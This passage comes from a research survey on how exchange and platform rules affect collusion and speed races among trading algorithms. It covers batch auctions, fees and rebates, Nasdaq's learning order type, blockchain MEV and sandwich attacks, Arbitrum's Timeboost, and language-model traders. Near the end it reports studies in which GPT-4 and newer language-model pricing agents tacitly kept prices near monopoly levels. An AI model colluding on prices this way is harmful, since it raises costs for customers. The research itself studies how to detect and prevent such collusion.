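Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that collusion becomes impossible as the time between actions shrinks, even if the firms can pay each other compensation. The firms can't solve this by acting quickly but reviewing prices less often. If early prices in a review period look normal, a firm can cheat for the rest of the period with little risk. If they look suspicious, each firm hopes the other will hold back enough to prevent a price war. When the time between actions is very long, cheating is too profitable before anyone can respond. Collusion is therefore most profitable when the time between actions is neither very short nor very long.

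Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested this prediction with 96 people. Participants played in pairs and could change their output every one, two or three periods. The researchers chose the noise and profits so that, in theory, collusion could last only with the two-period interval. Over the whole experiment, people cooperated about 25%, 25% and 21% of the time, with no significant differences. Cooperation declined with experience at the shortest and longest intervals but not at the middle one. By the last two games, cooperation was highest at the middle interval, though not significantly higher than at the shortest. The experiment therefore supports the theory only weakly, and only after people had practiced.

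If the theory applies to trading agents, batching could make collusion easier for some groups and harder for others. Informed traders who hide among noise traders may find it easier to collude in a batch auction, because each clearing provides more evidence than a single moment of continuous trading. The most dangerous batch interval depends on the amount of noise, and nobody knows whether it is close to a tenth of a second. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, price triggers survived only when noise was very low, so this risk looks small on busy exchanges.

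Market makers in a continuous order book are closer to the players who could see everything. A better quote appears on the screen at once, and a rival can match it within microseconds. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result doesn't cover such sudden, clear events. If a batch auction keeps quotes hidden until it clears, a market maker who undercuts can win a whole batch of orders before anyone responds. But this may protect only slightly against collusion. If auctions ran every tenth of a second, a trading day of six and a half hours would contain 234,000 of them, so an agent that cares about the whole day would lose very little by waiting for the next auction to retaliate.

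No published study appears to have compared how the same learning agents collude in a continuous market and in a batch auction. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tests language-model agents, but only under continuous trading. A proper comparison would repeat Tran and Yu's forced price cut in both markets. It would also have to vary what the agents can see independently of how often the market clears, because hiding quotes might reduce collusion even if batching itself has no effect.

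## Can fees and order allocation steer learning agents?

An exchange sets the fee on each trade, and in some markets it also decides which trader receives an incoming order. Both affect agents' earnings, so the exchange can use them to change what agents learn, even though it can't inspect the agents or tell their owners how to train them. Online shopping platforms have similar powers, and much of the early research on using such powers against learning agents concerns those platforms.

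### Sending customers to sellers who cut prices

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies a platform that shows each customer only the cheapest products. When sellers compete, the displayed products sell at cost, and customers gain even if the platform hides up to about 63% of the products for sale. But if sellers maintain a perfect cartel despite the rule, prices fall too little to make up for the lost choice.

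Under a stronger rule, the seller with the lowest price wins the display position and keeps it in the next round unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set amount. This makes it difficult for a cartel to punish a member that cuts its price.

Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 1 per item, the set amount is 0.30, and the platform shows one product at a time. With the paper's demand figures, a cartel would charge about 1.80, and each seller would earn an average of 0.276 per round. One seller undercuts slightly, wins the position, and then lowers its price to 1.30. The rival can only take the position back by charging less than 1.00 and selling at a loss. The seller at 1.30 earns 0.283 in every later round, which is more than its share of the cartel's profit, so the cartel fails however patient the sellers are.

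Johnson and colleagues tried both rules on pairs of Q-learning agents in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. Without either rule, the agents charged 1.68 when their products differed a lot, compared with a Nash price of 1.47, and 1.74 when their products were similar, compared with a Nash price of 1.10.

| Products | Rule | Change in price | Change in customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
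| Different | Show only the cheapest | −7% | −7% |
| Different | Protect the seller who cuts its price | −18% | +25% |
| Similar | Show only the cheapest | −8% | +35% |
| Similar | Protect the seller who cuts its price | −15% | +75% |

The protective rule produced these gains when 1% to 4% of customers could still see both products. The gains shrank sharply when every customer saw only one, probably because a hidden seller then earns nothing across a wide range of prices and can't learn which prices would win customers back. Agents that could see who held the display position learned better, and the 25% gain rose to as much as 50%.

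The results also depended on how the agents learned. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation rate, the protective rule helped buyers of different products in 68% of cases, and the simple rule did so in 13%. In the final version of the paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) explain that rules based on past behavior stop the agents from taking turns serving customers and splitting the profit.

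Best-price priority on an exchange is in effect the simple rule without the loss of variety, yet simulated market makers can still learn to keep spreads wide under it. The protective rule would be new to exchanges, but it suits them badly. Ben could lose his position for widening his quote even if the share had become riskier. If Cara offered a slightly better price than Ben, he would still get the order, and the investor would pay more than necessary.

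### A platform that learns its own rule

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a platform to choose which sellers to display. The platform set a maximum price and displayed every seller at or below it. In theory, a cap just above sellers' costs is close to ideal because it keeps prices low without hiding anyone. But if costs rise above the cap, the platform displays nobody and trade stops.

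The platform let two Q-learning sellers adapt to each new rule for 50,000 rounds, then scored the rule by customers' benefit over the next 30. It didn't need access to the sellers' algorithms. The rules it learned this way brought customers' benefit close to its maximum and clearly beat both of Johnson and colleagues' rules. When the platform instead scored its choices in every round, while the sellers were still adjusting, it did no better than the protective rule.

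A single fixed cap failed completely when Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' costs from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67. A cap that moved with the sellers' current prices worked much better, provided the platform's training had included random prices. These tests were small, with only two sellers and five possible prices, but changing costs are a more serious problem on an exchange, where a market maker's costs rise with volatility, which can change within seconds. A spread cap set in calm conditions could drive market makers away in a crisis.

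### Paying market makers for volume

Fees are less drastic than a cap, because market makers can still quote as widely as they like. Many US exchanges charge the trader who accepts a standing offer and pay part of that fee as a rebate to the market maker who posted the offer. This "maker-taker" arrangement makes volume more valuable. Suppose Ben can charge two ticks above the midpoint or one. Without a rebate, he needs twice as many orders at one tick to earn what he would at two. With a rebate of one tick per share, he earns three ticks per share or two, so he needs only 50% more orders.

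Han (2022), in *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?*, simulated two Q-learning market makers that quoted between one and four ticks from the midpoint. Investors sent fewer orders when trading cost more. The table shows the average quote plus the rebate, in ticks. Investors also paid the exchange 0.05 ticks whenever there was a rebate.

| Rebate | Agents with a weight of 0.95 on the next round | Agents with a weight of 0.99 |
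|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.79 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 2.04 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | Not reported |
| 0.5 | Not reported | 1.52 |

A rebate of 0.2 ticks narrowed the less patient agents' quotes to about one tick. A larger rebate only raised costs, because investors paid for it and quotes couldn't narrow further. The more patient agents kept their quotes wide at rebates of 0.1 and 0.2 ticks, so investors paid the fee on top of the wide spread. Han therefore suggests that regulators may need to set a minimum rebate as well as a maximum fee.

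Without a rebate, the agents didn't need to cooperate to quote wide, because two ticks was both the Nash equilibrium of a single round and the most profitable choice for the pair. With a rebate of 0.1, undercutting became profitable, yet 80% of runs with the less patient agents still ended at two ticks. That is better evidence of cooperation, though Han didn't test whether agents punished undercutting.

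The right rebate also varied with market conditions. When volatility rose by half, the less patient agents went back to quoting two ticks despite a rebate of 0.2. With six or more market makers, quotes were close to one tick without any rebate, so a rebate would only have made trading more expensive. An exchange can measure volatility and count its market makers, but it can't observe how much weight their agents put on future profit.

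Some exchanges do the reverse, charging market makers and paying the traders who accept their offers. In Han's simulation, this left quotes at about two ticks. Investors' costs fell to about 1.3 ticks only because the exchange passed them 0.7 ticks from the market makers. But the lower cost attracted more orders, raising the average from 9 to nearly 16 per market maker in each round.

### Rewarding tight quotes when risk is low

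In *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to encourage narrow spreads without penalizing dealers for real risk. They simulated ten dealers, each quoting between one and seven ticks from a reference price. The market switched at random between low-risk periods and high-risk ones, in which price shocks were typically five times as large.

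By default, the trading venue gave every dealer a tenth of customers' orders, whatever it quoted. The new rule changed this in about one round in five:

- Before the dealers quoted, the venue calculated a score from recent volatility and the size of the latest price change. A high score meant that risk was probably low.
- If the score was high enough and the venue hadn't used up its budget of interventions, it announced a strength, *u*, equal to the score.
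- After the dealers quoted, the venue let a fraction *u*/2 of the orders follow the quotes and divided the rest equally.

A dealer quoting *s* ticks therefore received this share of the orders:

(1 − *u*/2)/10 + (*u*/2) × e^(−4*s*) / (sum of e^(−4*s*) over all ten dealers)

Suppose the strength is 0.8, Ben quotes three ticks and the other nine quote six. Nearly all of the 40% of orders that follow the quotes go to Ben. He also gets a tenth of the remaining 60%, which brings his share to 46%. Each rival gets 6%. Customers trade the same total amount as before.

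### Why the dealers must relearn first

Sending more orders to the tightest quotes cuts customers' costs immediately, even if no dealer changes its behavior. But dealers may narrow their quotes to win the extra orders, or widen them in rounds when the venue doesn't intervene. A test in which dealers' quoting strategies are fixed would miss both responses.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained each group of dealers without the rule, then copied the group and let each copy relearn under a different rule for the same length of time. In one copy, the risk score determined when the venue intervened. In another, the venue intervened with the same strengths but at random times, so any difference in results between the two came from the timing. Because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs, they repeated the comparison with 20 separately trained groups.

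| Average half-spread customers paid, in ticks | Timed by risk score | Random timing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk periods | 6.307 | 6.347 | −0.040 |
| High-risk periods | 6.440 | 6.309 | +0.131 |
| All periods | 6.351 | 6.342 | +0.009 |

Customers' costs in low-risk periods fell in all 20 groups, so the effect of timing is consistent, but the reduction was less than 1%. Almost all of the spread in those periods was still profit above the dealers' break-even level. Customers paid more in high-risk periods because only 9% of the interventions fell there, compared with 19% under random timing.

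In an average run, customers saved 47.9 ticks in low-risk periods and paid 66.1 more in high-risk ones, summed over all units traded. The timing is worthwhile only if the venue values a tick saved in a low-risk period at more than 1.38 times (66.1/47.9) a tick in a high-risk one. Wu and colleagues show that a venue could justify a weight of about 1.57 if it thought the harm from excess spreads grew with their square. But an investor who has to sell during a crisis could reasonably want more weight on high-risk periods.

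In one further test, the venue announced the previous round's strength instead of the current one, and low-risk costs rose by 0.034 ticks. In another, it gave each dealer the orders that another dealer's quote had earned, and low-risk costs rose by 0.224 ticks. Dealers have little reason to offer tight quotes unless they see that doing so brings them more orders.

### Other learners and existing competition

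In the main tests, the dealers kept their original strategies and learned only an adjustment to them. Wu and colleagues also let dealers relearn their entire strategies, using two other methods. In MAPPO, part of the training system uses information from the whole market, as in the electricity simulation. The low-risk gain averaged 0.114 ticks and appeared in nine of ten groups, though its size was very uncertain. In IPPO, each dealer learns entirely alone, which is more realistic for competing firms. The average gain was positive but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

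The MAPPO tests also included a market with no intervention. Most of the fall in low-risk costs relative to that market came from intervening on a limited budget, and timing the interventions by risk added less. The small gain of 0.040 ticks measures only the value of that timing, so it probably understates the effect of steering orders.

The rule worked slightly better where some price competition already existed. When 5% or 10% of orders always followed the tightest quotes, customers in low-risk periods saved about 0.055 ticks and average costs fell overall, so the venue could justify the rule without favoring those customers. With 20 dealers, they saved 0.112 ticks and overall costs also fell. Customers in high-risk periods paid more in every version.

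On a continuous exchange, nearly all orders already go to the best quote. Wu and colleagues didn't test this case, and their rule is more relevant to markets where a venue or broker chooses among dealers. Even there, the default of equal shares is unusually favorable to wide quotes, because a dealer that narrows its spread wins no extra orders. This probably explains why spreads were so wide. When they forced a dealer to undercut, its rivals barely reacted and it lost no later orders, so they found no sign that rivals punished undercutting.

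### An order type that learns how long to wait

Wu and colleagues fixed their risk score before the tests began, whereas Nasdaq lets part of a live trading rule keep learning. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2023) describes the rule, which governs an order type called Dynamic M-ELO. These orders are hidden and trade at the midpoint, but only after a short wait and only with other orders that have also waited. The delay makes it harder for a sniper to exploit the order before the midpoint moves, but a longer delay also means missed trades. The original version had a half-second wait, which Nasdaq cut to ten milliseconds in 2020.

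In the new version, a reinforcement-learning model processes 142 kinds of data for each stock every 30 seconds. It either leaves the wait unchanged or adjusts it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds, within a range of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds. Nasdaq trained the model to complete more orders and to reduce mark-outs, which measure how far the price moves against a trader after a trade. If the midpoint becomes unusually unstable, a separate fixed rule raises the wait to 12 milliseconds for at least 750 milliseconds.

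Nasdaq retrains the model every week and uses the new version only if it performs better. The SEC has in effect approved a range within which retraining can change the rule. Nasdaq can change how much weight the model gives each kind of data without asking the SEC, but it needs approval to change which data the model uses or the limits on the wait. It must also warn traders if it expects retraining to change results by 10% or more.

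In Nasdaq's simulations, the share of orders filled rose by 20.3% and mark-outs fell by 11.4%. However, a timer that changed at random raised fill rates by about 22%, so the gain in fills probably came from shorter waits rather than from anything the model had learned. The simulations were based on trading in early 2022, so they couldn't show how traders would respond to the new rule.

Live trading has produced conflicting evidence. *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* (Basar, 2024) reports the chief executive's statement that volume and fill rates had each risen by 20%. But Nasdaq's monthly report for May 2024, when the rollout finished, showed lower fill rates than in March for every order size. They fell from 86% to 80% for the smallest orders and from 10.9% to 10.3% for the largest. Mark-outs were worse in six of eight trade-size groups. The overall fill rate could still have risen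 if traders had switched to smaller orders, which fill more often, or the chief executive may have been comparing different months. Nasdaq could settle whether the new timer improves fill rates by keeping the old one for a random selection of stocks.

The goal an exchange gives such a model matters as much as how well the model learns. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces*, studied a platform whose algorithm promoted products to maximize the platform's profit. The algorithm's effect on collusion depended on whether the platform's fees tied its profit to customers' welfare, as a charge per item sold can, or to sellers' profits. A model trained to maximize an exchange's fees on volume would have an incentive to attract investors with narrower spreads, but also to tolerate sniping.

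## Where does competition go when speed stops paying?

If trading firms no longer gain from faster cables, they could put the money they now spend on them into some other advantage, and investors might then save nothing.

How much firms would spend on a new advantage depends on how much profit is still available. In the sniping model, the profit at stake is two cents per news event, and snipers in a batch auction have to bid it away, so a firm can't earn it by being clever either. Firms would spend on a new advantage only to earn some other profit, and batching leaves at least five possible sources.

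| How firms could compete | Example | Does the spending improve prices? |
|---|---|---|
| Racing to the cut-off | Holding an order back until the last millisecond | Barely, since the next auction would reflect the same news |
| Forecasting better | Estimating a company's sales before it reports them | Yes, unless everyone is about to learn the same thing |
| Computing more per decision | Reading a whole announcement instead of its headline | Yes, if it prevents mistaken reactions |
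| Guessing others' orders | Spotting a fund that is splitting a large purchase | Only if the fund knows something about value |
| Influencing whoever runs the auction | Paying for a better position or an early look at orders | No |

The race to the cut-off is probably the least important form of competition, because little news arrives in the last moments before an auction and equally fast firms would bid away the profit from trading on it.

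Taking more time for forecasting and computation might help firms make fewer mistakes, since trades in about a fifth of the races in London had lost money a second later. But a firm that learns something half a second before everyone else takes money from slower traders without helping anybody make a better decision. Market makers also charge more when traders are better informed, and this can cost investors more in a batch auction than in a continuous market.

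Predicting other traders' orders also has mixed effects. If a fund is buying because of its own research, rivals who copy it bring the price closer to the asset's value but reduce the fund's reason to do research. If the fund is just investing new savings, rivals who copy it push the price away from value and make the fund pay more.

Influence over the auction is harder to study on stock exchanges, which have to follow published rules. Blockchains provide better evidence, because the people who decide the order of trades have often been free to sell places in that order.

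### A trade before and after the customer's

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, adding transactions in groups called blocks. Ethereum, where much of this trading happens, adds a block about every 12 seconds. Unlike trades in a batch auction, the trades in a block usually take place one after another at different prices, so a bot can profit from its position in the sequence.

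Many traders trade with a pool, a program that holds two assets and sets the price based on how much of each it has. A common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant. *A theoretical basis for MEV* (2023) describes a pool with six A tokens and six B tokens, whose product is 36. A customer who puts in three A tokens should get two B tokens, because 9 × 4 is also 36. But if pending trades are public, a bot can see this one and trade before and after it.

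| Step | Trader puts in | Trader gets | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot trades first | 3 A | 2 B | 9 A, 4 B |
| Customer trades | 3 A | 1 B | 12 A, 3 B |
| Bot trades again | 1 B | 3 A | 9 A, 4 B |

The bot gets its three A tokens back and keeps one B token. *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* (2025) uses the same pool with outside prices of $4 for A and $9 for B. Without the bot, the customer would have turned $12 into $18, but instead ends up with $9. The bot makes $9, which is the $6 profit the customer would have made plus the customer's $3 loss. The pool ends up with the same holdings as it would have without the bot, so the bot's trades don't change the pool's final price.

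This is a sandwich attack. The customer could have blocked it by refusing to accept fewer than two B tokens, but a strict minimum also makes trades fail when the price moves for ordinary reasons. Profits from controlling the order of trades are called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

### Early bidding wars

Ethereum miners, who assembled the blocks at the time, usually put the trades with the highest fees first, so bots soon began bidding against each other for earlier positions. For *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded these bids for nine months.

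In November 2018, someone offered to buy a little-known token at ten times the market rate, probably by mistake. A bot could make about $267 by buying the token cheaply and selling it to the buyer. Two bots sent 42 and 43 bids to trade first within about 13 seconds. The winning bid came after 4.9 seconds, at more than five times the opening fee, and cost about $5. The loser's trade failed but still cost about $1.50, because miners charged for failed trades.

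Daian and colleagues found that the winners of contested trading opportunities kept most of the revenue on average, and they suspected that bots were holding down their bids without any agreement. Replacing a speed race with an auction therefore doesn't guarantee that bidders will compete the profit away. The researchers estimated that these opportunities were worth at least $6 million in total, counting only the simplest kind of trade on a few exchanges.

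Speed still matters. A bid has to arrive before the block is complete, and *Equal Opportunity* (2025) notes that sandwich attackers often use faster connections to get ahead of their victims. According to *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026), bots on blockchains with low fees and fast blocks tend to send many copies of a trade instead of raising their bids.

The fees also gave miners a reason to misbehave. Daian and colleagues showed that miners could profit from rewriting recent blocks to capture old trading opportunities. Ethereum has since developed an auction in which specialist firms bid for the right to choose and order the transactions in the next block.

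### One price for the whole batch

A sandwich works only if trades in the same block get different prices. If they all clear at one price, a bot that buys and sells the same amount earns nothing. Andrea Canidio and Robin Fritsch have proposed a pool that clears this way, and Aldridge covers it among the possible remedies for MEV. Bots would still trade whenever the pool's price differed from the outside price, but competition between them would close the gap. In the example, the customer would exchange $12 of A for $12 of B, and the pool's owners would avoid the $6 loss from someone trading at the old price.

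CoW Protocol already runs batch auctions for customers' orders. Programs called solvers compete to find the best way to fill each batch, sometimes by matching customers with each other instead of using a liquidity pool. This is one of the more useful forms of competition because it rewards computation that gets customers better prices. But solvers see the orders before they are filled, so customers need protection against misuse of that information.

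*Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (2026) finds that orders sent through CoW are less exposed to sandwich attacks than orders sent publicly. The single price may not be the only reason, because CoW also hides orders from other traders. Secrecy alone seems to offer a lot of protection. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) studies layer-2 blockchains, which process trades separately and later record the results on Ethereum. It attributes the absence of sandwich attacks on these chains to private pending orders and modest trade sizes, and notes that the attacks could return if orders became public.

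Another option is to keep executing trades in sequence but take control of the sequence away from anyone who could sell it. *CLVR Ordering of Transactions on AMMs* (2024) proposes a rule that favours trades that keep the price close to its starting point, and proves that this prevents three-trade sandwiches. A stock exchange's batch auction could go further by hiding orders until the auction clears and giving everyone the same price. Traders would then have to trust the operator not to leak the orders or add its own at the last moment.

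### Selling the head start

Arbitrum, a layer-2 blockchain, tried selling the advantage of speed instead of removing it. It processed trades in order of arrival, but random network delays made arrival times unpredictable. Bots therefore sent many copies of the same trade in the hope that one would arrive first. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, model this as a lottery. If *N* bots compete for a prize worth *V*, and each copy costs *C*, each bot sends

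(*N* − 1)/*N*² × *V*/*C*

copies. With five bots, a $10 prize and copies that cost one cent, each bot sends 160. Together they spend $8 to win $10.

In April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions a 200-millisecond head start for one minute at a time. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and everyone else's trades are delayed by that amount of time. Capponi and Zhu's model predicts fewer copies overall because the losing bidders have less reason to race.

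In a comparison of Arbitrum with four other blockchains for two months before and after the change, repeated trades on Arbitrum fell by about 0.7 standard deviations relative to the others, and revenue from failed trades and the auction rose by a similar amount. A separate analysis of Arbitrum alone implies that repeated trades fell by 36% to 44%. This is good evidence that duplication fell, though something else that changed on Arbitrum at the same time could explain part of the drop.

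Later results are less favorable. Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, followed Timeboost until April 2026. Three firms won 99.74% of the auctions, and about 30% of the trades sent through the fast lane failed. The failure rate across all Arbitrum transactions fell only from 13.8% to 12.6%. This doesn't contradict Capponi and Zhu, because many failed trades aren't duplicates, but it shows that Timeboost left much of the waste in place.

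Bidders also had to forecast their profits, because each auction closes 15 seconds before the minute it covers. They mostly used the fast lane to trade against pools whose prices lagged behind those on other exchanges. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the ranking of bids matched the ranking of later profits, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For the minute being auctioned, the correlation was 0.45 for Wintermute and 0.34 for Selini Capital, the two main bidders. Over an hour, it was 0.80 for all bidders, which suggests they were better at predicting profitable hours than profitable minutes. These forecasts helped them decide what to pay for the fast lane, but did little to make the assets' prices more accurate.

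In *TimeBoost* (2025), Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues estimate that Wintermute and Selini made $1.07 million from fast-lane trades in August 2025, before paying $579,000 for access at auction. Excluding losing trades, which may have had other purposes, they made $2.14 million. The payment was therefore between 27% and 54% of the profit. It went to the organization that governs Arbitrum, while the pools' owners still bore the losses from outdated prices. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022) discusses designs that would pay such proceeds to the owners instead.

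### When the bidders stopped competing

On February 12, 2026, Wintermute and Selini largely stopped bidding against each other and began getting access through Kairos, a service that buys the fast lane and resells it. Kairos won 99.6% of the auctions over the next six days, usually at close to the minimum price. Arbitrum responded by raising the minimum from 0.001 to 0.0075 ether, Ethereum's currency. Only 194 of roughly 10,000 auctions then received a bid, and Arbitrum reversed the increase after a week.

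| | February 1–12 | February 25–March 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions won by Kairos | 1.4% | 78.4% |
| Price paid as a share of the highest bid | 62.7% | 14.8% |
| Auction payments as a share of fast-lane profits | 12.5% | 6.7% |

Wintermute's and Selini's trading profits stayed about the same, so the change seems to have mostly redistributed money. Öz and colleagues found no evidence of an explicit agreement. They also couldn't see the two firms' private payments to Kairos, so it isn't clear who gained. One of the researchers works for Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, and had little incentive to make the auction look bad.

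Banchio and Skrzypacz's simple learning agents competed fully in second-price auctions, but Wintermute and Selini largely stopped competing in one. Öz and colleagues suggest making winners pay what they bid, which could make it harder for bidders to hold back together, or raising the minimum price when markets are volatile. On past data, a volatility-based minimum would have brought in at least 80% of the sum of the highest bids. That calculation assumes bidders would behave the same way, which seems optimistic given how they reacted in February.

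Timeboost left the profit from outdated prices in place, and firms found new ways to compete for it and then to avoid competing. Batch auctions with a single price should work better because they shrink that profit. An arms race therefore need not always move elsewhere, but an exchange that changes only how traders capture the profit should expect them to adapt.

### When thinking takes seconds

Language-model agents could make speed an advantage again, though on a much slower timescale. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market where some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants or contractors. The shopping agents could search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

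The buying agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors. A business could therefore gain more from a faster agent than from a better product or a lower price.

These figures show that the agents stopped looking early, but not how much customers would lose, because a customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may search longer. *PriceBench* (2026), a more recent test of booking agents, still checks for this kind of bias before measuring what a model prefers.

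An exchange's matching software doesn't have this weakness, because it takes the best offer even if it arrived last. But a slow agent can still miss the auction. Suppose news arrives at a random moment, and one agent needs two seconds to respond while another needs five. The table shows how often the faster agent gets at least one auction before its rival can respond.

| Time between auctions | Chance that the faster agent has an auction to itself |
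|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 100% (about 30 auctions) |
| 1 second | 100% (about 3 auctions) |
| 30 seconds | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 1% |

An interval of a tenth of a second neutralizes a speed advantage of microseconds but does almost nothing about one of three seconds. A 30-second interval would mostly solve that problem, but it is longer than the 25-second interval Taiwan's exchange abandoned, and it would leave prices out of date for everyone, including traders whose programs can react immediately.

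Longer intervals would also encourage agents to think for longer. A firm with ten times the computing power could examine more possibilities before the same deadline, so firms would compete partly on computing power. Some of their spending on hardware would improve prices, but this competition would also favour the firms that can afford the most.

A stock exchange therefore shouldn't set its interval by how long a language model takes to respond. It makes more sense to use the model to choose what to trade and a faster program to manage the order. Pegged or gradual orders could handle part of that management on the exchange itself.

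Markets in which buyers compare written offers can wait much longer. A platform for hiring contractors could collect offers for several minutes and then show them all at once, since a short delay hardly matters for a job that starts next week. It should also shuffle the list, because some agents may favor a particular position. In the Microsoft experiment, the stronger models chose about equally among the first three search results, but one small model picked the third 57% to 67% of the time.

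## Do language-model traders behave like the simulated learners?

Most simulated agents so far learn by trial and error, starting from a blank table or network. The agents that retail customers now connect to their brokerage accounts run on language models, which have tendencies from their training on text and follow their owners' written instructions. Results from Q-learning simulations may therefore not apply to them.

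Early experiments suggested that the type of trader hardly matters. In 1962, Vernon Smith had people trade in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. Each person knew only their own price limit, yet within a few rounds prices settled close to the point where supply met demand. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found that programs bidding at random did nearly as well as people, provided they couldn't trade at a loss, so the results seemed to come from the rules rather than the traders.

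### Language models in Smith's market

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's experiment with language models. Eleven buyers valued the good at between $0.75 and $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had costs at the same levels. Supply meets demand at $2.00, where six pairs can trade. The sixth pair would gain nothing, so five trades are enough to capture the whole gain of $7.50 per round.

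Each session had five rounds. Up to 300 times a round, the software picked an agent at random, and that agent could improve on the best price on its own side, accept the best price on the other side, or do nothing. All the traders in a session used the same model, and each model had ten sessions. The table shows the final round.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Gains captured |
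|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human traders | 6 | $2.03 | 7 cents | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 23 cents | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 56 cents | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 31 cents | 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini moved fairly steadily towards the competitive price, as the people had. GPT-5.4 did worst, capturing 36% of the gains in the fourth round.

The agents mostly improved their offers one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 usually refused to trade until the gap between bid and offer had almost closed. Closing a one-dollar gap this way takes 100 offers, a third of the round. Random traders don't have this problem because their offers vary widely and often overlap. The double auction can stall when every trader holds out for the last cent, though it works well with careless traders and with people who will give up a few cents to make a deal.

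Struski and colleagues acknowledge that the 300-turn limit makes the failure look worse than it would on a real exchange. An owner would also soon notice an agent that hardly ever traded, and could rewrite its instructions. GPT-5.4's other habit could be more costly. Whichever side made the second opening offer almost always started at its own limit price, so it made no profit if someone accepted. A rival that knew this could make money by quoting first.

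These markets also give another reason not to infer collusion from prices. Although the market treats buyers and sellers alike, Gemini's sellers got 24 cents more than the competitive price on average, while GPT-5.4's got 18 cents less. Struski and colleagues point out that a price above the competitive level is suspicious only if honest agents would have reached the competitive price.

### The same agents under different rules

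*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) kept the traders fixed and compared five sets of exchange rules. Four buyers and four sellers could make up to three worthwhile trades per period. The rules included a continuous double auction and a call market, which collects sealed bids and offers and matches them all at once, much like a batch auction.

| Model | Gains captured in the call market | Gains captured in the continuous auction |
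|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 35% |
| Average | 89% | 72% |

The averages favour batching, but almost all of the difference comes from Gemini. Without it, the averages are 85% and 84%. The continuous auction was also unusually harsh, because each agent got only one turn per period. Unlike a trader on a real exchange, a buyer who arrived early and bid too low couldn't raise the bid later. The experiment is stronger evidence that the best rule depends on the model than that batching suits language models in general.

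Buyers got 84% of the gains when sellers posted prices and buyers could only accept or refuse, but 14% when buyers posted the prices. In both cases, the side that set the price gave away most of the gains, whereas a cartel would try to keep them.

### Prices that depend on the instructions

Language models can also keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. The agents saw each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. Each wrote notes to itself for the next round.

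Both versions of the prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit. When the prompt added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability", profits came close to the monopoly level. When it instead added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, prices averaged 1.69, well above the Nash price of 1.47 but below the monopoly price of 1.92. Agents with the first prompt also said in all 20 tests that lower prices sell more, so the wording changed their pricing without changing what they knew.

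These language-model agents needed at most 300 rounds, compared with about 850,000 for typical Q-learners. Putting less weight on the future made Q-learners compete. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer early profits to later ones, prices stayed at 1.69 and its notes mentioned price wars more often.

It isn't clear that the agents were punishing each other. With the first prompt, an agent matched about 10% of a change in its rival's price in the next round, and the estimates imply that it would match about 20% of a lasting change. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But Tran and Yu calculate that a seller that cared only about current profit would match 30 to 45% of a price cut, so the response may be too weak to count as punishment. Fish and colleagues didn't test this by forcing a price cut.

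They also tested first-price auctions, in which two GPT-4 agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6% when it stressed that higher bids win more often. Every bidder learned what bid would have won. This feedback had pushed Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners close to full competition, but it may have little effect on an agent whose instructions make it cautious about bidding.

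### Larger and newer models

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) ran a similar pricing game with nine models. The table gives the profit index for seven of them, with 0 as the Nash level and 1 as the monopoly level.

| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
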